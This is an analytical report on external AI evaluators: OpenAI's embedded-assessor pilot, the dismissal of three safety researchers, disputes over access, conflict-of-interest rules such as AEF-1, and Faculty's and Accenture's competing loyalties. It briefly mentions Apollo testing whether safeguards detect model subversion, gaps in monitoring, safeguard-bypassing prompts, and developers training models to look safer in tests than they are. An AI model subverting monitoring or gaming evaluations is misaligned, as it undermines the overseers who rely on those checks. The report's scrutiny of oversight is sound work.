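If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the full story but can't publish it yet. The subject is within its scope, because one of the claims it is testing concerns subversion during internal use, and it has access to monitoring systems. If the records show a three-day gap, Apollo has independent evidence and can report the failure, subject to redactions and any disclosure period. If it doesn't have the relevant records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could say, for example, that it had asked OpenAI to confirm information relevant to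 the monitoring of internal use, that OpenAI had refused, and that Apollo was therefore less confident in its conclusion. Readers would know that something was missing, but probably not that the monitoring had been off for three days.

Asking for an attestation could also expose the engineer. Suppose fifteen employees are on the approved list and only two of them knew about the monitoring failure. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the failure, OpenAI will have only two suspects. Apollo could disguise the source by asking about many periods at once or by requesting all the logs for the month, but the engineer would have to trust Apollo to do this well.

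The other assessors at OpenAI could do less with the same information. METR could pursue the failure if it affected the training run METR is studying, but otherwise it would be outside the agreed scope. Transluce is studying alignment tests and couldn't publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire would most likely tell OpenAI's own researchers, who might then fix the monitoring quickly without the public hearing about it.

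### The three dismissals

The engineer in this case would also have heard that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

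Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He thinks OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

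Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next.

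On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between internal and external researchers. They also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI rejected their account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also claimed the misconduct went beyond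 sharing information with an outside organisation.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared, and employers often avoid such details for legal reasons. The researchers have given more specific accounts, but they may not know everything the investigation found, and they have an interest in how people see their dismissal. They may also have broken a rule that OpenAI doesn't normally enforce so strictly. To settle this, outsiders would need to see the policy, the material the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

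The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI was justified. Employees know that OpenAI fired METR's main contact and that he says nobody explained what he had done wrong, so their safest choice is to tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce their fear of speaking by publishing clear rules on what employees can tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

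Korbak and Balesni's worst fear for METR, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from it, hasn't come true. METR published its critical test of OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, and OpenAI included METR in the November pilot. However, METR got a narrower assignment than it had proposed. Whether the dismissals had anything to do with this is unknown, and concern about trade secrets could explain it just as well.

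### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees matters because "they help you find your blind spots".

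Access to Slack would be useful for a similar reason. Assessors can only request documents they know exist, but while reading routine messages they may come across a problem that nobody thought to mention. The messages also contain personal information and trade secrets, so OpenAI has some reason to restrict access, but it could still let assessors search the channels where staff discuss safety.

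All three dismissed researchers regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers what he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo comes closest, since it will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion, but a company could pass that test while breaking other promises. He still welcomes the pilot, partly because no one forced OpenAI to run it. So does Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow, but thinks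 these are reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

Mother Jones objects to the amount of access, and also argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say over much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each of them. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The same criticism applies to Anthropic to some extent, because Anthropic also decides which evaluators get which tier. METR has far more freedom inside Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, but Anthropic still chose to admit it.

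OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns so that the industry can establish good practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord, but thinks it telling that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

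OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but it had detailed proposals to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and METR had proposed in October that experimenters should ideally have the access of "an employee studying similar questions". Anthropic had also announced terms that OpenAI could have copied. The lack of a standard explains why the pilot might need adjusting later, but not why assessors can't read Slack or talk freely to employees, since Altman had already promised them access like an employee's.

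The pilot therefore doesn't provide what Altman promised, though OpenAI could still do so by expanding it. The clearest plans for expansion are Transluce's return in early 2027 and METR's broader assessment of the monitoring systems, which still depends on an agreement about scope. In late November thezvi was still describing the terms that OpenAI had announced on the 16th. He reported one encouraging change since then, OpenAI's release of data on how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) had changed over time. This gives outsiders more information about the models but doesn't give the assessors more access to the company.

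## Staff ties and conflict-of-interest rules

An evaluator's staff can have reasons to go easy on a company even if the company pays the evaluator nothing and can't block its reports. They may have worked there, own its shares, live with one of its engineers or hope to work there. The contracts at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly restrict what the companies can do, so evaluators also need conflict-of-interest rules for their staff. The main public rules are in AEF-1, METR's policy and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

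### How ties between people can affect findings

Many evaluators used to work for AI developers. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later worked for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, and now runs Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman includes among the supposedly independent groups around the Forum. Former employees know how a company works and which questions its managers would rather avoid. But they may trust old colleagues' explanations too readily or hold a grudge, so it's often unclear which way a past job would bias them.

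Evaluators may also have to assess something they worked on. According to Bak-Coleman, Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. He probably wasn't checking his own results, since the two subjects are different enough, but readers would still want to know about the earlier work.

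Former staff sometimes also keep a financial interest in the company. Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may hold shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator could require new recruits to sell their holdings, but a recruit with locked-up shares could not comply.

The hope of a future job can be a stronger incentive than shares. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and could earn $900,000 at the company she is assessing. If she expected to stay four years, the job would be worth an extra $2.4 million to her. If a harsh report would lower her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, softening the report would be worth $240,000 to her on average. A colleague with $1 million of the company's shares would lose $10,000 if the same report lowered their price by 1%. These numbers are invented, and a harsh report could even improve her chances, because some companies want to hire people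 who have proved they can find faults. But a rule that covers shares and not job offers could easily miss the larger incentive.

Friendship influences evaluators less directly. An evaluator whose close friend trained a model may find it unpleasant to call the model dangerous, or may believe the friend's private assurance that a problem is under control. METR has disclosed close relationships of this kind, as NPR reported, and has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with AI company staff. In a shared building, evaluators can learn things that nobody would put in an email, but they also eat lunch near the people they criticise. Neither tie is evidence that METR changed a finding.

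The field is small enough that the same people reappear in different roles. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce, according to Bak-Coleman. The Forum's letter also lists him as a co-founder of an AI insurance company. Michael Chen moved from METR to California's emergency services office, where Chen advises senior officials on serious AI incidents, according to a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Such moves spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that the people best able to criticise an evaluator's work may be its staff's former colleagues or its future employees.

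### The job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time of METR's assessment of the company, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company being evaluated. Bak-Coleman uses the case to show that the question is too narrow.

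METR's answer was accurate, because the evaluator was discussing a job and didn't yet have one. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own process disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks as well as answering the checklist. The case is therefore evidence of a weakness in the checklist, not of concealment. Bak-Coleman doesn't name the evaluator, describe their part in the work or say whether they took the job. Job talks with a junior engineer who cleaned data would be much less worrying than talks with the person who decided how to interpret it.

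The conflict mattered more than usual for two reasons. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, so a job that came with shares could have been very valuable. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement and couldn't check whether a conflicted evaluator had influenced it.

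In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He can say how Anthropic behaved, but not whether an evaluator's own hopes affected their judgement.

The report doesn't show whether the talks influenced it. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but investors might have welcomed it, so it's hard to say what an evaluator trying to please the company would have written. It would be better to have a colleague without ties to Anthropic repeat the job candidate's part of the analysis and compare the results.

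METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument more plainly. This shows that METR's ties to the company don't prevent all criticism, though they could still affect how far it goes.

### The provisions of AEF-1

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and covers independence, access and transparency. Evaluators attach its checklist to their reports and answer the questions about themselves. The provisions most relevant to ties are these:

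- Control (section 2.2): the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This rules out an evaluator that the developer owns or runs.
- Disclosure (section 2.4): the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- Shares (section 2.4, item 3): the evaluator has to disclose an ownership stake held by the developer's competitor.
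- Employment (section 2.4, item 5): the evaluator has to state whether staff on the project "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Section 2.2 sets a condition that an evaluator either meets or fails. Section 2.4 covers disclosure, so an evaluator with an employee of the company on its team would apparently have to explain the tie but would not be automatically disqualified. Relying on disclosure makes the standard easy to adopt, but it leaves readers to decide how much a tie matters, often without knowing what the conflicted person did.

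The general duty in section 2.4 is broader than the checklist's specific questions. Bak-Coleman objects that none of those questions would catch a job offer from the company being evaluated, but such an offer is a potential conflict in the ordinary sense, so an evaluator who hid it would arguably breach the standard. METR's record is mixed. It disclosed the job talks although no specific question covered them. But Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR, worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of his former job in that report's checklist.

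Some of the evaluators that use AEF-1 also helped create it. METR reported in November 2025 that its staff had contributed, and the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce. Bak-Coleman adds that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references are self-citations and that it ignores the extensive research on conflicts of interest in other fields. Professions often write their own first rules because few other people understand the work, but specialists in medical or financial conflicts would probably have noticed some of the gaps.

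### METR's policy and the Forum's letter

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Its policy also includes a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and how the person contributed to the work. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

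METR's test asks staff to imagine how an outsider would react to a tie. It can cover pending job offers, old friendships and ties that nobody thought to list. It also takes account of the person's role, which the AEF-1 questions on employment and shares don't. But staff may misjudge an outsider's reaction if, for example, they consider it normal to share a building with company employees because everyone they know does. METR could ask an outside reviewer to apply the test instead.

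Under the test, the job talks would probably count as a serious conflict if the candidate had an important part in interpreting Anthropic's data. Disclosure would then satisfy only half of METR's policy, which also requires METR to reduce the conflict where possible. The assessment lasted about eleven weeks, so METR could perhaps have moved the candidate to other work, unless nobody else could do the job.

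The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 goes further than AEF-1 on organisations, because its minimum conditions on ownership and other business apply to every leading AI company and not just the one under assessment. It also covers access and freedom to report:

- Embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.
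- They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without interference.
- Companies should be able to redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

The letter has much less about individuals. Evaluators must "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest", but there is no minimum rule on an employee's shares, relatives or next job, perhaps to keep the letter short. But close access makes personal ties more likely, because people who spend months in a company's offices make friends there, and managers see who they would like to hire.

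Many of the signatories, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, run evaluation organisations that could gain work if companies follow the letter's advice. Other signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, have no such obvious interest. All signed in a personal capacity.

### The gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with rules in science and medicine. The journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. If AEF-1 used a similar period, its checklist would probably have covered Cunningham's job at OpenAI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' standard form asks authors about the past 36 months. Authors can usually still publish after disclosing a tie, so evaluators wouldn't lose any staff if AEF-1 added a question about past work.

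Under the American accounting profession's code of conduct, an auditor who is considering a job with a client must tell their firm and stop working on that client's audit until the matter is settled. An AI evaluation organisation could adopt the same rule immediately. The rule relies on staff to report their own job talks, but anyone who hid them would be breaking a clear rule rather than exploiting a badly worded question.

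A competitor can bias an evaluator against the company it is assessing, so AEF-1's gap on competitors matters. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but section 2.2 wouldn't prohibit Anthropic from controlling Goodfire, because Anthropic isn't the company under assessment. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any such control. The Forum's letter largely closes the gap for embedded work because it excludes evaluators owned or governed by any leading AI company.

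Ties through relatives are harder to cover. AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. In Bak-Coleman's invented case, the evaluator's sister runs the company and their father has invested in it. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal either tie. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for auditors cover more relatives for jobs than for shares. They treat an auditor as conflicted if a parent, sibling or adult child holds a key accounting or financial position at the client. AEF-1 could similarly include a question about close relatives who lead the company or work on the model under evaluation.

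| Gap in AEF-1 | Possible change | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Recent jobs and consulting | Ask about the past three or four years | Yes, for disclosure |
| Pending job offers | Require staff to report job talks and leave the evaluation | Mostly, if staff report them honestly |
| Control by a competitor | Extend section 2.2 to all leading AI companies | Yes |
| Relatives | Ask about parents, siblings and adult children in relevant jobs | Partly, because friendships are hard to define |
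| Donors' shares in AI companies | Require evaluators to ask large donors and publish the answers | Partly, because pooled funds hide individual donors |
| Hope of future access | None within AEF-1 alone | No, because the company controls the next invitation |

After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, which he then critiqued. He reports no other response. The standard includes a question about current jobs but not recent ones. The Forum could fairly defend an early version as setting minimum conditions, and it already acknowledges in its letter that "far more work will be necessary". But that doesn't explain the omission, since a question about recent jobs would have added only a line or two.

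A longer checklist would also have limits, because evaluators fill it in for one project at a time. American rules for federally funded medical research put a continuing duty on each researcher. RAND's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Public Health Service-Funded Research* describes how RAND applies these rules by training researchers and requiring them to disclose relevant financial interests, both foreign and domestic. An evaluator that kept a register of such interests would know about an employee's shares before assigning that employee to a project, and could give the work to someone else instead of disclosing the conflict afterwards.

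### The cost of excluding people

Disclosure rules place little burden on an evaluator, but excluding everyone with ties to AI developers could leave it with too few people to do the work. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and its website lists fewer than 30 technical staff. If METR excluded everyone who had recently worked for an AI developer, owned its shares or had a close friend there, it might struggle to fill a team that size. Developers also hire from the same small pool, so an evaluator can't easily replace the people it excludes.

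An evaluator with no ties might also lack relevant experience, and could miss a serious problem that a former employee would have spotted quickly. Fortune's article on Brundage's institute treated finding enough qualified auditors as a separate task. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that covered both qualifications and independence.

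Evaluators can solve part of this problem by limiting what a conflicted person does. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to any company as a conflict of interest if the company's product competes with one in their medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain OpenAI's training systems to an evaluation team and help it choose what to ask for, while colleagues without ties to OpenAI interpret the results and write the conclusions. The former employee could still influence the team by choosing which evidence it sees, so this arrangement works best if someone else can inspect the same records.

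Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Epoch AI, uses a similar range of remedies for its own staff. Depending on the conflict, it may disclose it to the other people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the employee from the investigation. Its lawyers consider how strong the conflict is and whether a suitable replacement exists. Considering replacements is sensible in a small field, but it can excuse the worst conflicts, because the most specialised evaluator is the hardest to replace and also the one whose judgement matters most. In that case, an evaluation organisation could at least bring in an outside reviewer, even one with less expertise.

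Stopping staff from leaving an evaluator for a developer is harder. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining another employer. If an evaluator and a developer agreed not to hire each other's staff, they might break competition law. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include cooling-off periods, but OpenAI hasn't said how long they last.

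American financial regulation avoids this difficulty by restricting the audit firm instead of the employee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, a firm can't audit a public company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. Koivula and Tlaie use Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a warning for AI. But Enron's chief accounting officer had left Andersen about ten years before the scandal, so a one-year rule wouldn't have applied to him by then.

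Copying this rule for AI could backfire. If METR had to stop assessing Anthropic for a year whenever Anthropic hired one of METR's evaluators, Anthropic could block METR's assessments by hiring one person. Applying the rule only to very senior jobs, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, would reduce this risk but would miss most of the researchers who move. A safer version would let the evaluation organisation continue its work but require a second team to recheck the work of anyone who joined the company within a year.

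Rotation may suit embedded work better. Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants, and the commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. An AI evaluator could likewise move its staff between companies before they became too close to any of them. Each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems, and companies might object to people taking their secrets to a rival. Rotation also needs several qualified people for each post, so it would work better if evaluators could afford to train and keep them.

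## Serving governments and companies at the same time

An evaluator whose staff have no ties to AI companies can still have a conflict of interest as an organisation, because its clients want different things from it. Faculty, a British firm, has tested AI for both the UK government and AI developers, and now belongs to a consulting company that sells services based on one developer's models. Irregular, an Israeli startup, ran security tests for four competing developers. Both firms need companies to trust them with secrets, and they also need outsiders to believe their findings.

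### What scientists, officials and companies want

Scientists want to know exactly how an evaluator ran a test, so that they can repeat it and check the result. Officials want an answer before they have to make a decision, from someone who doesn't seem to favour a party or a company. In a £5 million contract notice on Find a Tender, a British procurement site, the UK's AI Security Institute asked for research and evaluations to "support key decision-makers". The institute describes its mission there as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI, so a late answer is of little use to it. Companies want an evaluator to keep their secrets and to describe faults precisely enough for engineers to fix them.

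Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. Scientists would want to see the exact prompt and all 100 transcripts. The developer would want to receive them privately and have time to fix the fault. An official whose department is about to buy the model needs to know this week whether to postpone the purchase. With 100 attempts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 400 attempts, and the official may not be able to wait that long.

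The three audiences all benefit from an accurate result, and a precise description of the fault helps scientists as well as the developer's engineers. The audiences mostly disagree about when the evaluator should report, how much it should publish, and who should see the findings first.

### Theories of expertise between science and politics

Sociologists and political scientists have studied similar conflicts for decades, mostly in environmental policy, medicine and think tanks. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Scientists do boundary-work when they describe science as separate from some other activity, usually to gain authority or money, or to protect their freedom.

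One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave popular lectures. Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation when he was competing with the church for authority, but stressed theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Each description was true of part of science. Gieryn also looked at a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials wanted to restrict publication of research that might help the Soviet Union. The report separated basic science from technology, which made it easier to argue that scientists should remain free to publish.

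Gieryn's theory predicts that an AI evaluator will describe the limits of its work differently to different audiences. It might emphasise neutral measurement to a government and practical help to a developer. After a failure, it might argue that the fault lay outside the science of testing. These descriptions can all be honest, but a reader who sees only one could misjudge what the evaluator does.

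In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), the political scientist David Guston described organisations that bring scientists and politicians together, produce work that both can use, and answer separately to each. He argued that this double accountability makes them more stable, because an organisation that leans too far toward politicians loses the support of scientists and so becomes less useful to the politicians too.

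Guston used the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment as one of his examples. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it tried to write reports that either party could use. Congress closed it in 1995, so answering to both sides doesn't guarantee an organisation's survival.

If Guston is right, an evaluator could be better protected from client influence with both a government and a developer as clients than with either alone. However, a developer isn't a substitute for the scientific community in his argument, because it has products to sell. The protection also works only if both clients can see the same work. If each pays for a separate report, neither can tell whether the evaluator went easier on the other.

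The sociologist Thomas Medvetz was less optimistic in *Think Tanks in America* (2012), arguing that think tanks operate between universities, politics, business and the media, and get some of their standing from each. They need academic credentials, political contacts, donors and press attention, but too much of one can make them lose another. They have to look intellectually independent to the public while assuring funders that they will be useful. Medvetz also argued that the growth of think tanks pushed independent academics to the margins of public debate, since politicians and journalists had other experts to call.

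On this view, the AI evaluators that best balance their audiences will be the most successful, even if others are better at testing. University researchers who work slowly and publish everything could lose influence to them. Medvetz's theory is hard to test, though, because a sceptic can interpret any display of independence as a performance for the public. Turning down a profitable contract is better evidence of independence than merely claiming to be independent.

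David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, including Guston, proposed three criteria in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003). They had studied efforts to connect research with decisions in areas such as climate forecasting and water management.

- Credibility: whether the technical evidence and arguments are good enough.
- Salience: whether the work is relevant to the decision someone has to make.
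- Legitimacy: whether the process was fair, unbiased and respectful of people's differing values and interests.

Cash and colleagues found that efforts to improve one of these usually weakened the others somewhat. If officials help choose the questions, for example, the answers will be more useful to them, but scientists may suspect political interference. Similarly, an AI evaluator that works inside a developer should get better evidence and write more useful reports, but outsiders may doubt its fairness. The theory also predicts that even excellent tests will have little influence on people who think the process is rigged.

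Guston and Medvetz disagree about whether answering to several parties strengthens an expert organisation or limits its freedom to think. For AI evaluators, this probably depends on whether the clients can check each other's influence. Faculty's clients mostly could not, judging from the public record of its contracts.

### Faculty's government contracts

Faculty started in 2014 and had served more than 250 customers by January 2026, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). It built the early warning system that Britain's National Health Service used during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety. So before its acquisition, Faculty was already building AI systems for governments and testing AI for both governments and developers.

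Government procurement records show how the testing work grew. In October 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the award notice *AI Safety Research Services - Taskforce Faculty* (2023). The taskforce in the title became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute.

Contracts Finder (2024), another official procurement site, lists a contract worth £1,054,475 that ran from 11 January to 11 April 2024. Faculty was to research models that handle more than one kind of data, a system for breaking models' safeguards, the obfuscation of biological data, and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim) for the institute. The institute made a direct award, choosing Faculty without a competition. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for ‘content store’* had also reported that Faculty won testing work from the institute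 by direct award.

The institute awarded the contract directly, without comparing Faculty with its rivals through a competition, so the contract is weak evidence that Faculty was the best firm for the job. A direct award can still be sensible when a new institute needs specialists quickly. According to Contracts Finder, Faculty received a later contract worth £298,630, which ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The order form, *DPS Schedule 6* (2024), shows that the institute placed it through a standing purchasing system for AI services.

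For that contract, the institute wanted a partner to map possible attacks on selected closed-source AI systems and the safeguards those systems had. Serving two kinds of client becomes awkward in work like this. Suppose a developer has told Faculty in confidence that one of its safeguards doesn't work in some languages, and the institute then pays Faculty to survey safeguards, including that one. Faculty would have to either break its promise to the developer by using what it knows, or leave the weakness out and give the government a worse survey than it could have written, without the government knowing.

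Faculty could avoid this by giving the survey to staff who had never worked for the developer. Those staff might find the weakness independently or miss it. Faculty could also tell the institute which systems it had confidential knowledge of, and let the institute hire someone else for those. There is no public evidence that this problem came up during the contract.

The conflict could also run in the other direction. A developer might hope that a firm with government contracts will tell it which attacks worry officials. The developer could then train its model to resist those attacks, which would make the model look safer in the government's tests than it is.

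These two safety contracts were worth about £1.35 million together. Computing put Faculty's public sector contracts at roughly £45 million over three years, including much work unrelated to testing AI. Faculty therefore had reason to stay on good terms with the government as a whole. If its work under an AI Security Institute contract had embarrassed another department, Faculty could have lost more money than the contract was worth.

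Faculty's political history also matters for its legitimacy. *Computing* described it as the preferred data science partner of Dominic Cummings and Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. Cummings relied on the firm again early in the pandemic, when he was the prime minister's chief adviser. Officials want an adviser that looks neutral, and a firm's opponents may long remember its early clients. But this history doesn't suggest that Faculty's tests were biased, and the safety contracts came years after Cummings had left government.

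### Accenture buys Faculty

On 6 January 2026 Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that the companies hadn't disclosed the terms, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal* put the value at about $1 billion. Faculty's roughly 400 staff were to join Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer.

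Four weeks earlier, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a much closer commercial partnership. Anthropic (2025) described the main parts:

- About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.
- Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment".
- The companies would form a joint business group and sell a joint product to heads of corporate IT departments.
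- They would both invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing new services based on Claude.

The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers as of December 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

Faculty hadn't changed its methods or its staff, but it now had an owner with a large interest in Claude's success. An acquisition can immediately change an evaluator's independence, so clients and readers need to know about an evaluator's owners as well as its contracts.

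### The Anthropic contract of 18 September 2026

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but a month later only METR had it, and Faculty's access was more limited.

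Neither company has published the fee that Anthropic pays directly to Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a figure that many news reports led with and that is easy to mistake for the contract price. The two companies describe the purpose of this investment differently. Anthropic wrote that the money would build capacity "in this area", meaning independent evaluation. Accenture wrote that it would go to "AI safety", which could include research that Anthropic would have done anyway.

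Neither company has committed to spending the money. Accenture attached a standard legal warning that such statements are not "promises that goals or targets will be met". The $1 billion investment would be very large for this field. Spread over five years, it would be $200 million a year, more than twenty times what METR spent in 2024. That is about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

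*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) focuses on the direct payment and on Accenture's position as a major user of Claude Code. The direct payment creates the ordinary incentive to keep a client happy. Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates several other incentives, some of which conflict.

| Accenture's role | Likely effect of a harsh finding about Claude | Would payment by someone else help? |
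|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid evaluator | Anthropic may not renew the contract | Yes |
| User of Claude | Accenture learns about a risk to its own business | No need, because a user wants accurate findings |
| Seller of services based on Claude | Customers may delay or cancel projects | No |
| Partner in joint products | The products become harder to sell | No |

Accenture uses Claude, so it has a good reason to find faults in it. If Claude Code introduces security holes, for example, they could end up in software that Accenture writes for its customers. But Accenture only needs to know about such faults privately. A public report could help its competitors and worry its customers.

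Accenture's consulting business is probably a bigger problem than its evaluation fee. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic pays Accenture $30 million a year for evaluation, and Accenture earns $1 billion a year from projects based on Claude. A report that put off 5% of those customers would cost Accenture $50 million in sales, more than the whole fee. Accenture would still have this conflict if a neutral fund paid for the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the same day as the contract, would exclude Accenture because of this other business.

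Accenture is partly protected from losing money over a harsh report on Claude. It had struck a similar deal with OpenAI a week before its partnership with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Customers who became nervous about Claude could switch to ChatGPT and pay Accenture to install that instead. The OpenAI deal reduces Accenture's interest in protecting Anthropic, but creates a conflict if Accenture evaluates one developer while selling its rival's product. It also doesn't protect Accenture from findings that apply to both developers, and Accenture would lose most from a report that persuaded its customers to wait before using any advanced AI.

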